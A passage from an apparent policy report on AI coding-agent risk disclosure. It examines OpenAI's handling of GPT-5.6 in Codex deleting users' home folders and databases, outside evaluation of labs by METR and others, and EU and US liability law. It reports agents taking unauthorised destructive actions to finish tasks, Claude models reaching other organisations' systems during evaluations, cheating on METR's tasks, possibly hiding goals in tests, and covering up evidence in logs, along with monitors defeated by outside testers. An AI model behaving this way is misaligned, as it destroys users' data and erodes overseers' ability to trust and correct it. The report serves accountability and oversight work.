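In OpenAI's system card, a developer message is a set of instructions to the model, so Sottiaux probably meant by the first of these measures that OpenAI would tell the model to be more careful. That might reduce the risk but would not inform anyone of it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* instead took the measure to mean documentation for developers. IT Magazine's *GPT-5.6 Codex löscht Anwender-Dateien* reported that OpenAI wanted to improve its notices about access rights so that users would understand the settings.

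If so, OpenAI had partly reversed its decision to release GPT-5.6 without the extra cautious prompting that earlier models had, although the new instructions probably concerned a different mistake.

Two secondhand accounts from August describe the changes that followed. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI instructed Codex not to reuse system environment variables such as HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletion commands, and added safety training to discourage destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays The Decoder, reports that Codex now verifies the target of any deletion command before running it, and that OpenAI removed a way for full access to be turned on unintentionally.

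That last change matters for judging the disclosure because some users may have had full access on without choosing it. Those users would not have accepted its risks, and they might never have seen a warning that appeared only when they switched it on. Neither account reports how many users this affected.

Neither account mentions a published post-mortem, though Daily News summarises an explanation by Sottiaux that may be the one he promised. Neither gives a version number for the fixes or any test results, so a user could not tell from either account whether their own copy of Codex had the new checks or how well the checks worked.

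### The card against the entry form

The table compares OpenAI's 9 July disclosure with the eight fields of a complete entry. It covers the card's account of Sol as a coding agent.

| Field | What OpenAI provided | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Sol in OpenAI's internal coding work | Permission mode, sandbox setting, harness version |
| Failure mode | Destructive actions beyond the task, with three incidents | Loss of files on the user's own computer |
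| Trigger | High reasoning settings (suspected); prompts that stress persistence | Full access; a login to a live system |
| Measured frequency | Higher than GPT-5.5, but "low" | Counts in the text |
| Severity | A definition of level 3 | Whether users could recover what they lost |
| Safeguard | Supervise the agent, especially in long sessions | The sandbox and automatic review |
| Accepted remainder | Reducing the behaviour was a major focus of research | Who accepted the risk for this release, and why |
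| Evidence | Simulation, internal monitoring and a caveat about outside use | Counts that an outsider could check |

The failure mode was the strongest field in OpenAI's disclosure. The account of the virtual machine incident is specific enough for a reader to recognise the danger in a request like "delete these three machines". Scope and safeguard were the weakest fields, because OpenAI had a control that would have limited many of these losses but did not mention it beside the warning.

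The advice to supervise the agent was hard to follow in the sessions where supervision mattered most. With full access on and no automatic review, the agent doesn't stop for approval, so the user has to notice a bad command while it is running. Shumer's session had lasted over an hour and involved several sub-agents. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked OpenAI to make the Stop button end the running process. This suggests that even an attentive user may have had trouble interrupting a deletion.

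The warning also covered a somewhat different failure from the one that deleted home folders. In the virtual-machine and credential incidents, Sol took unauthorised actions to finish the task. Sottiaux described the home-folder deletions as mistakes in which the model was trying to use a temporary folder and deleted the wrong one. OpenAI did mention careless destructive actions in the card, so the warning had some relevance. But a user who responded with stricter instructions would still have been exposed to a mistake involving HOME. The Decoder linked the deletions to the card's description of a model that takes destructive action instead of asking, which fits the virtual-machine incident much better than the home-folder deletions.

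For the same reason, even if OpenAI had published its severity-3 rate, that rate might not have included these deletions. The monitor checks the model's reasoning for signs of misalignment. If the reasoning describes a routine clean-up of a temporary folder, the monitor could overlook a deletion that goes wrong.

### Could the data-destruction test have caught it?

OpenAI's test of accidental data destruction focused on whether an agent overwrote a simulated user's changes to the project. An agent could pass by leaving those changes alone, even if it deleted files elsewhere.

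The test could have caught a deleted home folder only if a task led the agent to set up a temporary home folder and the deletion also removed the changes the test was checking. The deletion might remove those changes if the project were stored inside the home folder. Even then, the score would not have distinguished a lost home folder from an overwritten edit.

OpenAI could have added a home folder full of planted files and checked them after every run, but doing enough runs to catch a very rare failure would have been expensive. If the agent deleted the folder once in 10,000 runs, OpenAI would have needed about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen.

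Testing the guard directly takes much less work. A tester can give the harness commands to delete a disposable home folder and see whether it blocks them. The commands should refer to the folder by the variable HOME, by its full path, and through a link. The tester should also try a short Python script that deletes the folder without using the usual commands. The tester doesn't have to wait for the model to make a mistake, and OpenAI could have run this test before 9 July.

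OpenAI also had some reason to think of it. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user reported on 7 March that Codex, running GPT-5.4 with full access, had deleted files from the desktop and several other folders outside the project. Another GPT-5.4 user wrote there that Codex had been asked to delete unnecessary files in a project but had started deleting the whole drive, and that 700 GB was lost. These reports are unconfirmed and don't show that HOME was involved, but they were enough to justify a test and a line in the disclosure, especially since OpenAI hosted the forum.

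### Did OpenAI warn its users?

There is a good case that it did. OpenAI published unflattering incidents from its own offices, reported that the new model was worse than the old one in this respect, and advised people to supervise it. It also put the finding in the summary on the first page of the card. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes the losses as happening despite prior warnings from OpenAI. A security team that read the card closely could have banned unattended use of Sol before anyone lost a file.

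The case against the disclosure is that its warning reached specialists more easily than users. The summary on the first page mentions the behaviour in the second half of a point about cybersecurity, and the details start on page 18 of about 80. Someone switching on full access in Codex had little reason to open the document. Anyone who did would have learned that the rates of the behaviour were low and that the results were weak evidence about use outside OpenAI, but not that full access increased the possible damage.

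What Codex displayed when a user switched on full access therefore matters, but the wording it used in July is not established. An auditor at OpenAI could settle this by finding the text of any warning in the release record for that week. The "Elevated Risk" label in OpenAI's security documentation was better than nothing, but users can't tell from it what they could lose.

Some evidence indicates that the product did not explain the setting well enough. One user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* had turned on full access because the agent couldn't create files in the sandbox without running Python scripts, and apparently saw the setting as a way around an inconvenience. Sottiaux's plan to guide more users towards safer modes also suggests that OpenAI thought too many people were using full access.

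OpenAI gave companies and researchers a fair warning about a class of failures. It did much less to warn individuals deciding whether to turn on full access, who needed a one-sentence warning next to the setting. OpenAI could have written that sentence without new research, because its documentation already explained how the sandbox limited the agent.

### The entry for 9 July

A fair rewrite can't use what OpenAI learned a week later, so the entry below doesn't mention HOME. It draws on the system card, OpenAI's documentation of the sandbox and the forum reports from March. X, Y and N stand for counts that OpenAI must have had in order to compare the two models.

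| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access: no sandbox, no approval prompts and no automatic review |
| Failure mode | The agent deletes files or cloud machines that you did not ask it to delete |
| Trigger | Only if the agent can write outside the project or has a login to another system. In one case, it could not find the machines it had permission to delete. We suspect it happens more often at the highest reasoning settings. We have seen stronger effects when instructions stress persistence |
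| Measured frequency | Not measured for deletions alone. For all serious misbehaviour, X of N replayed staff turns, against Y of N for GPT-5.5. Not measured outside OpenAI |
| Severity | You may permanently lose anything that has no separate backup. Colleagues who share your systems may lose work too |
| Safeguard | Keep the sandbox on, and remove logins that the task doesn't need. If you must use full access, use a disposable machine. Watching the session may not be enough, because a deletion can finish before you stop it |
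| Accepted remainder | No decision recorded |
| Evidence | GPT-5.6 system card, 9 July 2026; users' reports of deletions outside the project with GPT-5.4, March 2026, not reproduced |

Only OpenAI could fill in the row on the accepted remainder. It released Sol knowing that the model did these things more often than its predecessor, so someone had accepted the risk, at least until a fix was ready. The entry should name that person's role and give their reasons.

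This entry would have given Shumer a reason to turn on the sandbox or use a disposable machine, even though it would not have predicted how he lost his files. Either precaution would have protected most of what he lost. Lemos could have removed the agent's login to the live database.

### The amended entries for 16 July

After Sottiaux's explanation, OpenAI could have added a narrower entry for the home folder. The 9 July entry should also stay in force, because the new finding did not reduce the risk to cloud machines.

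| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | GPT-5.6 in Codex. Most reports involve full access with no sandbox and no automatic review |
| Failure mode | While using a temporary folder, the agent deletes your home folder instead |
| Trigger | The agent tries to point the variable HOME at a temporary folder, then deletes the real home folder by mistake. We have not yet established why |
| Measured frequency | A handful of reports. We have not measured a rate |
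| Severity | One user reported losing almost every file on a Mac. The loss is permanent without a separate backup |
| Safeguard | Turn on the sandbox. It limits deletions to folders the agent may write to, which can still include your project. Automatic review should reject this kind of command, but we have not published its miss rate |
| Accepted remainder | No decision recorded. We are preparing changes to Codex but have no release date yet |
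| Evidence | OpenAI's investigation of users' reports, 16 July 2026. Post-mortem to follow |

The database needs its own entry, which can be shorter:

> With full access on, GPT-5.6 Sol may run tests that erase a live database. This can happen only if the agent has a login that lets it delete data there. We know of this from one user's report in July 2026. We have not reproduced it or measured how often it happens. We recommend giving the agent a login to a test database instead.

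A person about to switch on full access needs something shorter still:

> Full access lets the agent delete any file your account can delete, without asking you. GPT-5.6 has deleted users' home folders by mistake. Keep the sandbox on if this computer holds the only copy of anything you need.

### Updating the disclosure after the incident

OpenAI's first explanation appeared on Sottiaux's account on X. This was quick, and the press spread it widely, but someone using Codex that day might not have seen it. A notice in Codex could have gone to everyone who had full access turned on, including anyone who didn't know it was on.

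OpenAI should have updated the system card too. By late August, the company had added a dated passage on prompt injection but had not noted the deletions next to the findings on coding agents. Readers still saw the assurance that rates were low, with no sign that users had since lost files. A dated line with a link to the explanation would have fixed this and kept the original text as a record of what OpenAI had disclosed at launch.

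When a fix arrives, the entry should be revised again to give the first Codex version that includes it, describe the commands used to test it, and keep the warning for people on older versions. "Verifies the target of deletion commands" is too vague, because a script can delete files without using a command that the harness recognises. If OpenAI has tested only the common commands, the entry's claim about the fix should be limited to those.

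OpenAI should also avoid marking the whole class of failures as fixed. By early November, the GitHub user lasertiger had reported in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that Codex damaged a Linux server after being told to reboot it, at a cost of more than $10,000. The report concerns a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, and nobody has confirmed it. If it is accurate, a check on deletion targets might not have helped, because an agent can destroy a server's containers without touching a home folder.

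Other makers could have used OpenAI's July explanation as a test case for their own agents. It had been public for weeks when Claude Opus 4.8 deleted Guillemot's home folder in August. Tom's Hardware traced that loss, too, to a variable in a clean-up step.

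## Checks by evaluators, researchers and auditors

How much of a disclosure outsiders can confirm depends on what the maker lets them see and run. Readers of the GPT-5.6 system card couldn't check its claim that rates of misbehaviour were low, but anyone with that month's version of Codex could have turned on full access and noted what warning appeared.

| Access | Claims it can confirm | Claims it leaves on trust |
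|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the maker has stated and when, and whether its statements agree with each other | Whether the statements are true |
| Use of the product | Default settings, warnings, prompts and what the sandbox blocks | The maker's test results, which models run on its servers, other customers' incidents |
| Tests with safeguards off | What the model can do and tends to do when nothing stops it | How often the same situations arise in ordinary use, and how well the shipped safeguards work |
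| Internal logs, test records and staff | Counts, versions, omitted incidents and the reasons for decisions | Whether the logs include everything that happened |

### Public documents only

For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked up 45 details about each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. They used documentation, websites, demos, published papers and governance documents. Where they could, they also created accounts to look at the products, but they didn't test how the agents behaved. Seven of the researchers divided the work by question rather than by agent, to keep the answers consistent across products, and a second person reviewed every answer. They then gave the developers four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

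In the June 2026 version of their paper, Staufer and colleagues report finding no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Developers can still send corrections, so anyone who cites this count should give its date. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the rest. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with some information in all eight safety fields. Manus had information in one, as did Moonshot AI's agent.

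An index also needs checking, because its counts can be inconsistent. The paper names four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But in a case study it counts only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini. The difference may come from how the researchers treated documents such as OpenAI's 2025 text on Codex, which was an addendum to a model's system card.

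An empty field doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found nothing public, and "None" only when they confirmed that something didn't exist. A company may keep its results private, or publish them in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two that the Index covers. The safe conclusion is that a buyer who relied on public documents would have had no results to read.

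A filled field can be nearly as uninformative as an empty one. HubSpot states that a security company carried out penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in) on its agent product, but gives neither the method nor the results. A reader can therefore confirm little beyond the fact that HubSpot makes the claim.

Readers can check some results for consistency using documents alone. For example, arithmetic raised a question about the 6.6% miss rate in Anthropic's auto mode results, but answering it requires more access.

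### Using the product

Anyone who can install an agent can check its default settings, read its warnings and try to get past its sandbox using disposable files. Yao and colleagues found the missing safeguard in opencode by running the product.

A researcher could also set up tasks likely to lead Claude Code to take overeager actions, then measure the share that auto mode lets through. The result would be useful to current users, but it would apply only to the classifier Anthropic was running that week, so a rate of 10% wouldn't prove that the published 17% was wrong.

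A claim is much easier to refute by testing than to confirm. If a maker states that its agent never deletes backups, one reproducible deletion disproves the statement, but a month without a deletion is only weak evidence for it.

Outside tests can also uncover behaviour that the maker's own tests missed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran two Claude models on its own software tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. METR warns that the two counts aren't directly comparable, because it used different infrastructure for each model and didn't look for cheating in exactly the same way. The cheating by Opus 4.6 was still enough for METR to question how much Anthropic's own assessment of the model's behaviour had caught.

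### Tests with safeguards off

Some evaluators can test a model without the safeguards that apply to ordinary users. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute reported on 4 August that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the test.

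This is good evidence that the model can go beyond its instructions when nothing blocks it. Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of runs, though, so readers can't work out a rate. They also can't tell from the incident how the model would behave in a product with the safeguards on.

Evaluators can also test without safeguards to measure how often the agent makes overeager attempts, a rate that a company needs alongside auto mode's miss rate. An evaluator could turn off the classifier, give the agent a fixed set of tasks in a disposable environment and count the attempts.

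These tests can themselves cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An evaluator who turns off a model's safeguards should therefore confirm before the first run that the environment is isolated, and record how they confirmed it.

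### Internal logs, test records and staff

Anthropic's first public account of those incidents covered only three. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

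No reader of the original disclosure could have spotted the omission. METR hadn't spotted it either, but Anthropic found it because an outsider was about to look. A reviewer with access to the transcripts could now read a random sample of those the scan didn't flag, since Anthropic relied on its own model to decide which transcripts mattered.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, starting in October 2025 with a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025). In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe, which would be a much greater harm than deleted files. But the reviewers compared Anthropic's statements with evidence that the public can't see, and a disclosure about file deletion needs the same check.

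For the review published in March 2026, METR saw the full text of a report on Opus 4.6, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version. It also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions causing a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It was unsure about Anthropic's claim that the model couldn't hide bad goals during testing, partly because a model may recognise a test scenario as artificial. It also thought Anthropic had too little evidence of what the model was unable to do.

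Anthropic revised its draft in response, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. Some of the private answers changed METR's view of the published results. Anthropic told METR that one experiment, on whether the model could secretly carry out a suspicious side task, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This slightly reduced METR's concern about that ability, but also made it slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

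A second review, published in May, focused on one sentence from Anthropic: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The participants were 16 employees whom Anthropic had asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Their answers were Anthropic's main evidence that the model couldn't automate research and development.

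The public system card already showed that five of the 16 participants had first answered differently. Three had said that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR learned through private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered no. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says an accurate summary would be that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one didn't directly answer the question.

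METR also had the survey questions, and pointed out that the lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same answer as one who thought there was none. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because it had other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. The evidence from public use didn't exist on the day of the release, when readers most needed the disclosure.

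METR (2026) published two versions of this review on 8 May, when Anthropic hadn't yet changed the report's public text. One reviewed the report as it stood, and the other allowed for the corrections METR expected. Publishing both was sensible, because a reader who saw only the second might never learn what had been wrong.

Access to logs also has limits. In its March review, METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% to nearly 100%. If monitoring covers a random tenth of sessions and an agent misbehaves in ten of them, the monitor has about a 35% chance of missing all ten. The agent itself can also make logs wrong. METR's *Updates* page carries a warning from October that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so developers should protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

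The monitor may also miss problems in the activity it covers. The same page describes two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks trying to defeat a developer's internal monitoring, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October. Both found new vulnerabilities. A developer that uses such a monitor to support the claim "we have not observed this" should disclose whether anyone outside the company has tried to get past it.

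### Graded audits and embedded evaluators

METR's reviews differ so much in access that "reviewed by METR" doesn't always mean the same level of scrutiny. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another section of the same report, METR also had extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

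*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much confidence a review deserves. At the first level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system, with access to several versions and settings and limited private information. The second level takes months at least. Auditors interview staff and see unredacted safety documents, samples of test logs and information on past incidents. They can also remove every safeguard to examine its effect. The third and fourth levels are meant to give auditors still more confidence.

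METR's March review has features of two levels in this scheme. It took about three weeks, which suggests the first level, but METR saw an unredacted report, which belongs to the second. A disclosure that cites an outside review should therefore state what the reviewers saw and how long they had, even if it also gives a level.

Developers have since promised evaluators much closer access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and is in early talks with others.

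Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms on which six METR employees work at Anthropic. They have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was cut.

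With this access, the team could read the test record for auto mode, count the misses among the 52 actions and ask the people who labelled the actions how they decided. It could also find out what Anthropic knew when it made auto mode the default. METR may not spend its time on questions like these, since its reviews so far have concentrated on catastrophic risks.

There are few results yet. METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains nothing from the embedded team. METR's November review of Anthropic is not the team's work, because it began earlier under a separate arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive supported Amodei's proposal in September, but the company had not presented its own plan by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

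### Can the reviewers be independent?

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture has two reasons to avoid alarming conclusions: Anthropic pays it, and it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

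A pooled fund would stop an evaluator's income from depending on one client. It would help less if the developers who paid into the fund also chose their own evaluators, because an evaluator with a reputation for harsh findings might get little work. Someone other than the developer needs to choose the evaluator. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of a risk report, could do this. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August report.

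METR is in a better position financially. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research* page, although developers have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it can't review internal records unless a developer lets it in, and an organisation that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Staufer and colleagues didn't need an invitation for the Index, but they had no internal records to check.

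The developer's control over publication was a serious weakness in METR's earlier reviews. Anthropic could veto the March and May reviews entirely, and it could still veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues because they had agreed their terms before the new policy. It vetoed none of the three, but readers can't tell from a published review whether a developer has blocked another. The embedded team's terms fix this, at least on paper.

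Redactions are harder to deal with. Before the November review came out, Anthropic cut a good deal of METR's evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's disclosure that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

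He may be right about that, but the public then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR states whether the redactions affected its conclusions, which helps readers decide how far to trust a review. A second evaluator could also read the unredacted version and report whether it supports the published findings. That would cost more and give another group access to secrets, so it makes most sense where the conclusion depends heavily on the redacted evidence.

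A developer can also end an evaluator's access altogether. Reviewing several companies at once is a partial remedy. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR did this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If the participants agree in advance that the evaluator may name any company that withdraws, withdrawing becomes more embarrassing, though it would still be legal unless a statute required the audit.

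The amount of work also limits these checks. METR received Anthropic's sabotage report in February and had two weeks to send back a draft review. The embedded team has more time but far more to read. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security executive Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks, the example Anthropic follows, have teams of resident examiners and processes that have been examined for decades. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable.

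More people would help, but findings from a longer review also arrive later. METR's November review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, nearly four months earlier. That delay may be tolerable for a judgement about long-term risk, but a coding agent's default mode or reviewing model can change in a few weeks, so the version reviewed might no longer exist when the findings appear. Evaluators could publish dated findings on individual claims as they confirm them, starting with the safeguards users rely on most, and leave the overall judgement for a later report. An embedded team is well placed to do this because it can see a change before it ships.

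## What the law requires and what it punishes

The main AI safety laws in the European Union and the United States would not have required OpenAI to warn Codex users that full access put their home folders at risk. These laws deal mostly with catastrophes, or with uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Deleted files and leaked passwords fall mainly under more general laws. Product liability can make a company pay for damage, and consumer protection law punishes deceptive claims, but neither specifies what a risk disclosure must contain.

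The table gives the position in December 2026. "Frontier" models are those trained with the most computing power.

| Rule and status | Who it covers | What they must say, and to whom | Who checks | Penalty | Does it reach deleted files or leaked keys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems: from December 2027 or August 2028 | Makers of AI for listed uses, such as hiring, or for regulated products | Instructions, to the organisations using the system | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office if the maker also built the model | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights |
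| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models: enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Makers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | The AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Possibly, if the harm is serious enough |
| EU Product Liability Directive: for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makers, importers and some sellers | No set text, but instructions affect whether a product is defective | Courts | Compensation | Deleted private data, yes; work data and leaks, no |
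| California SB 53: in force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and release reports, to the public; critical incidents, to the state | The Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | Only as part of a catastrophe |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405: signed in September 2026 | Outside assessors and auditors of AI | Assessors' annual reports, to the state | A state agency | None for makers that decline an assessment | Depends on what the assessors test |
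| New York RAISE Act: from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, to the public; incidents, to the state within 72 hours | A new state office and the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Rarely |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act: in force | Most businesses | No set text, but claims must not deceive | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Orders, with fines for breaking them | Yes, if the maker misled consumers about them |

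### The European AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to requiring the kind of entry described earlier. Under Article 9, the maker must first reduce risks through design, then add controls for those it can't eliminate, and inform the organisations that use the system. It must also judge the remaining risk acceptable. Article 13 requires instructions that give the system's tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may be dangerous, including foreseeable misuse. A maker that followed both articles carefully would fill in most of the eight fields.

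A general coding agent usually falls outside these rules because writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes ranking job applicants and scoring people's credit. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products. A company that adapted a coding agent to rank applicants could legally count as the maker of a high-risk system and take on these duties.

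Even then, both articles concern only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A leak of customers' personal data would count, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, but the loss of a company's source code probably would not. The EU has postponed the duties until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

Other parts of the Act cover the models inside agents. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), the makers of these models must address risks that include chemical and nuclear incidents, cyber offences and AI acting outside human control.

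Makers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to property" but doesn't specify whether a wiped database qualifies. Reports go to the regulator, so a user choosing a permission mode might never hear of them. The Act also requires makers to explain a model's limitations to other companies that build products on it. When OpenAI builds Codex on its own model, there is no other company to receive that explanation.

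Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand information from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered outside evaluations and how makers monitor models after release.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it did so because, although the companies had reported incidents, the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents have been doing. A duty to report alone can't fix that. Anthropic's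 first search, for example, missed one of its four incidents.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

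That dispute may soon lead to formal proceedings. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, may do more for users. Its main duties are due to apply from December 2027, when makers will have to tell users about foreseeable uses of a product that could create significant cybersecurity risks. For a coding agent, this could include using a setting that lets planted instructions make the agent leak stored passwords.

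### Compensation for deleted data

The new Product Liability Directive will give more help to someone who has already lost files. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own national law. This one treats software as a product, including software that runs on the maker's servers. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that a claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The damage can include destroyed or corrupted data, and Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* adds that the claimant can recover the cost of restoring the data.

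Suppose an agent deletes a home folder in Germany in 2027. If the agent was defective, the owner could claim for family photos but not for a client's code, because the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes. Its preamble excludes data with any professional use, although Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the exclusion as covering only data used "exclusively" for work. The Directive applies that word to other property, such as a laptop. Only individuals can claim, so a company that lost its live database would have to rely on its contract with the maker or on other national law. A leaked password is not covered either, because the Directive treats leaks as separate from destruction and corruption.

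The Directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product within scope, so a coding agent released before that date may still be covered later. Makers update these agents often, so the exact version will matter in court.

Some countries may not have their national laws ready by the deadline. By June, Hungary had adopted its law and ten other countries had published drafts. Ireland had promised to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

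Warnings carry some weight under the Directive, but they can't make up for a defect. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. To decide this, a court considers the product's instructions and presentation along with its design and foreseeable use. According to the preamble, a maker can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

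In Claude Code's bypassPermissions dialog, users accept responsibility for the agent's actions. Under the Directive, a maker can't exclude its liability by contract, so accepting the dialog would not by itself defeat a claim. Anthropic could still argue that the user was partly at fault, which can reduce or remove the compensation. That argument would be stronger if the dialog had told the user which files were at risk and how to protect them.

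If a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, including test and release records. If the maker fails to do so, the court will presume the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

In the United States, liability for inadequate warnings depends mainly on state law. A maker can generally be liable if a reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the lack of one made the product unreasonably dangerous. A developer who had lost a database would also face the difficulty that courts disagree about whether software is a product, and many states don't allow product claims for purely financial losses. Because a database has no physical form, the developer might have to argue that the loss wasn't purely financial before the court considered the warning.

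### Frontier laws in the United States

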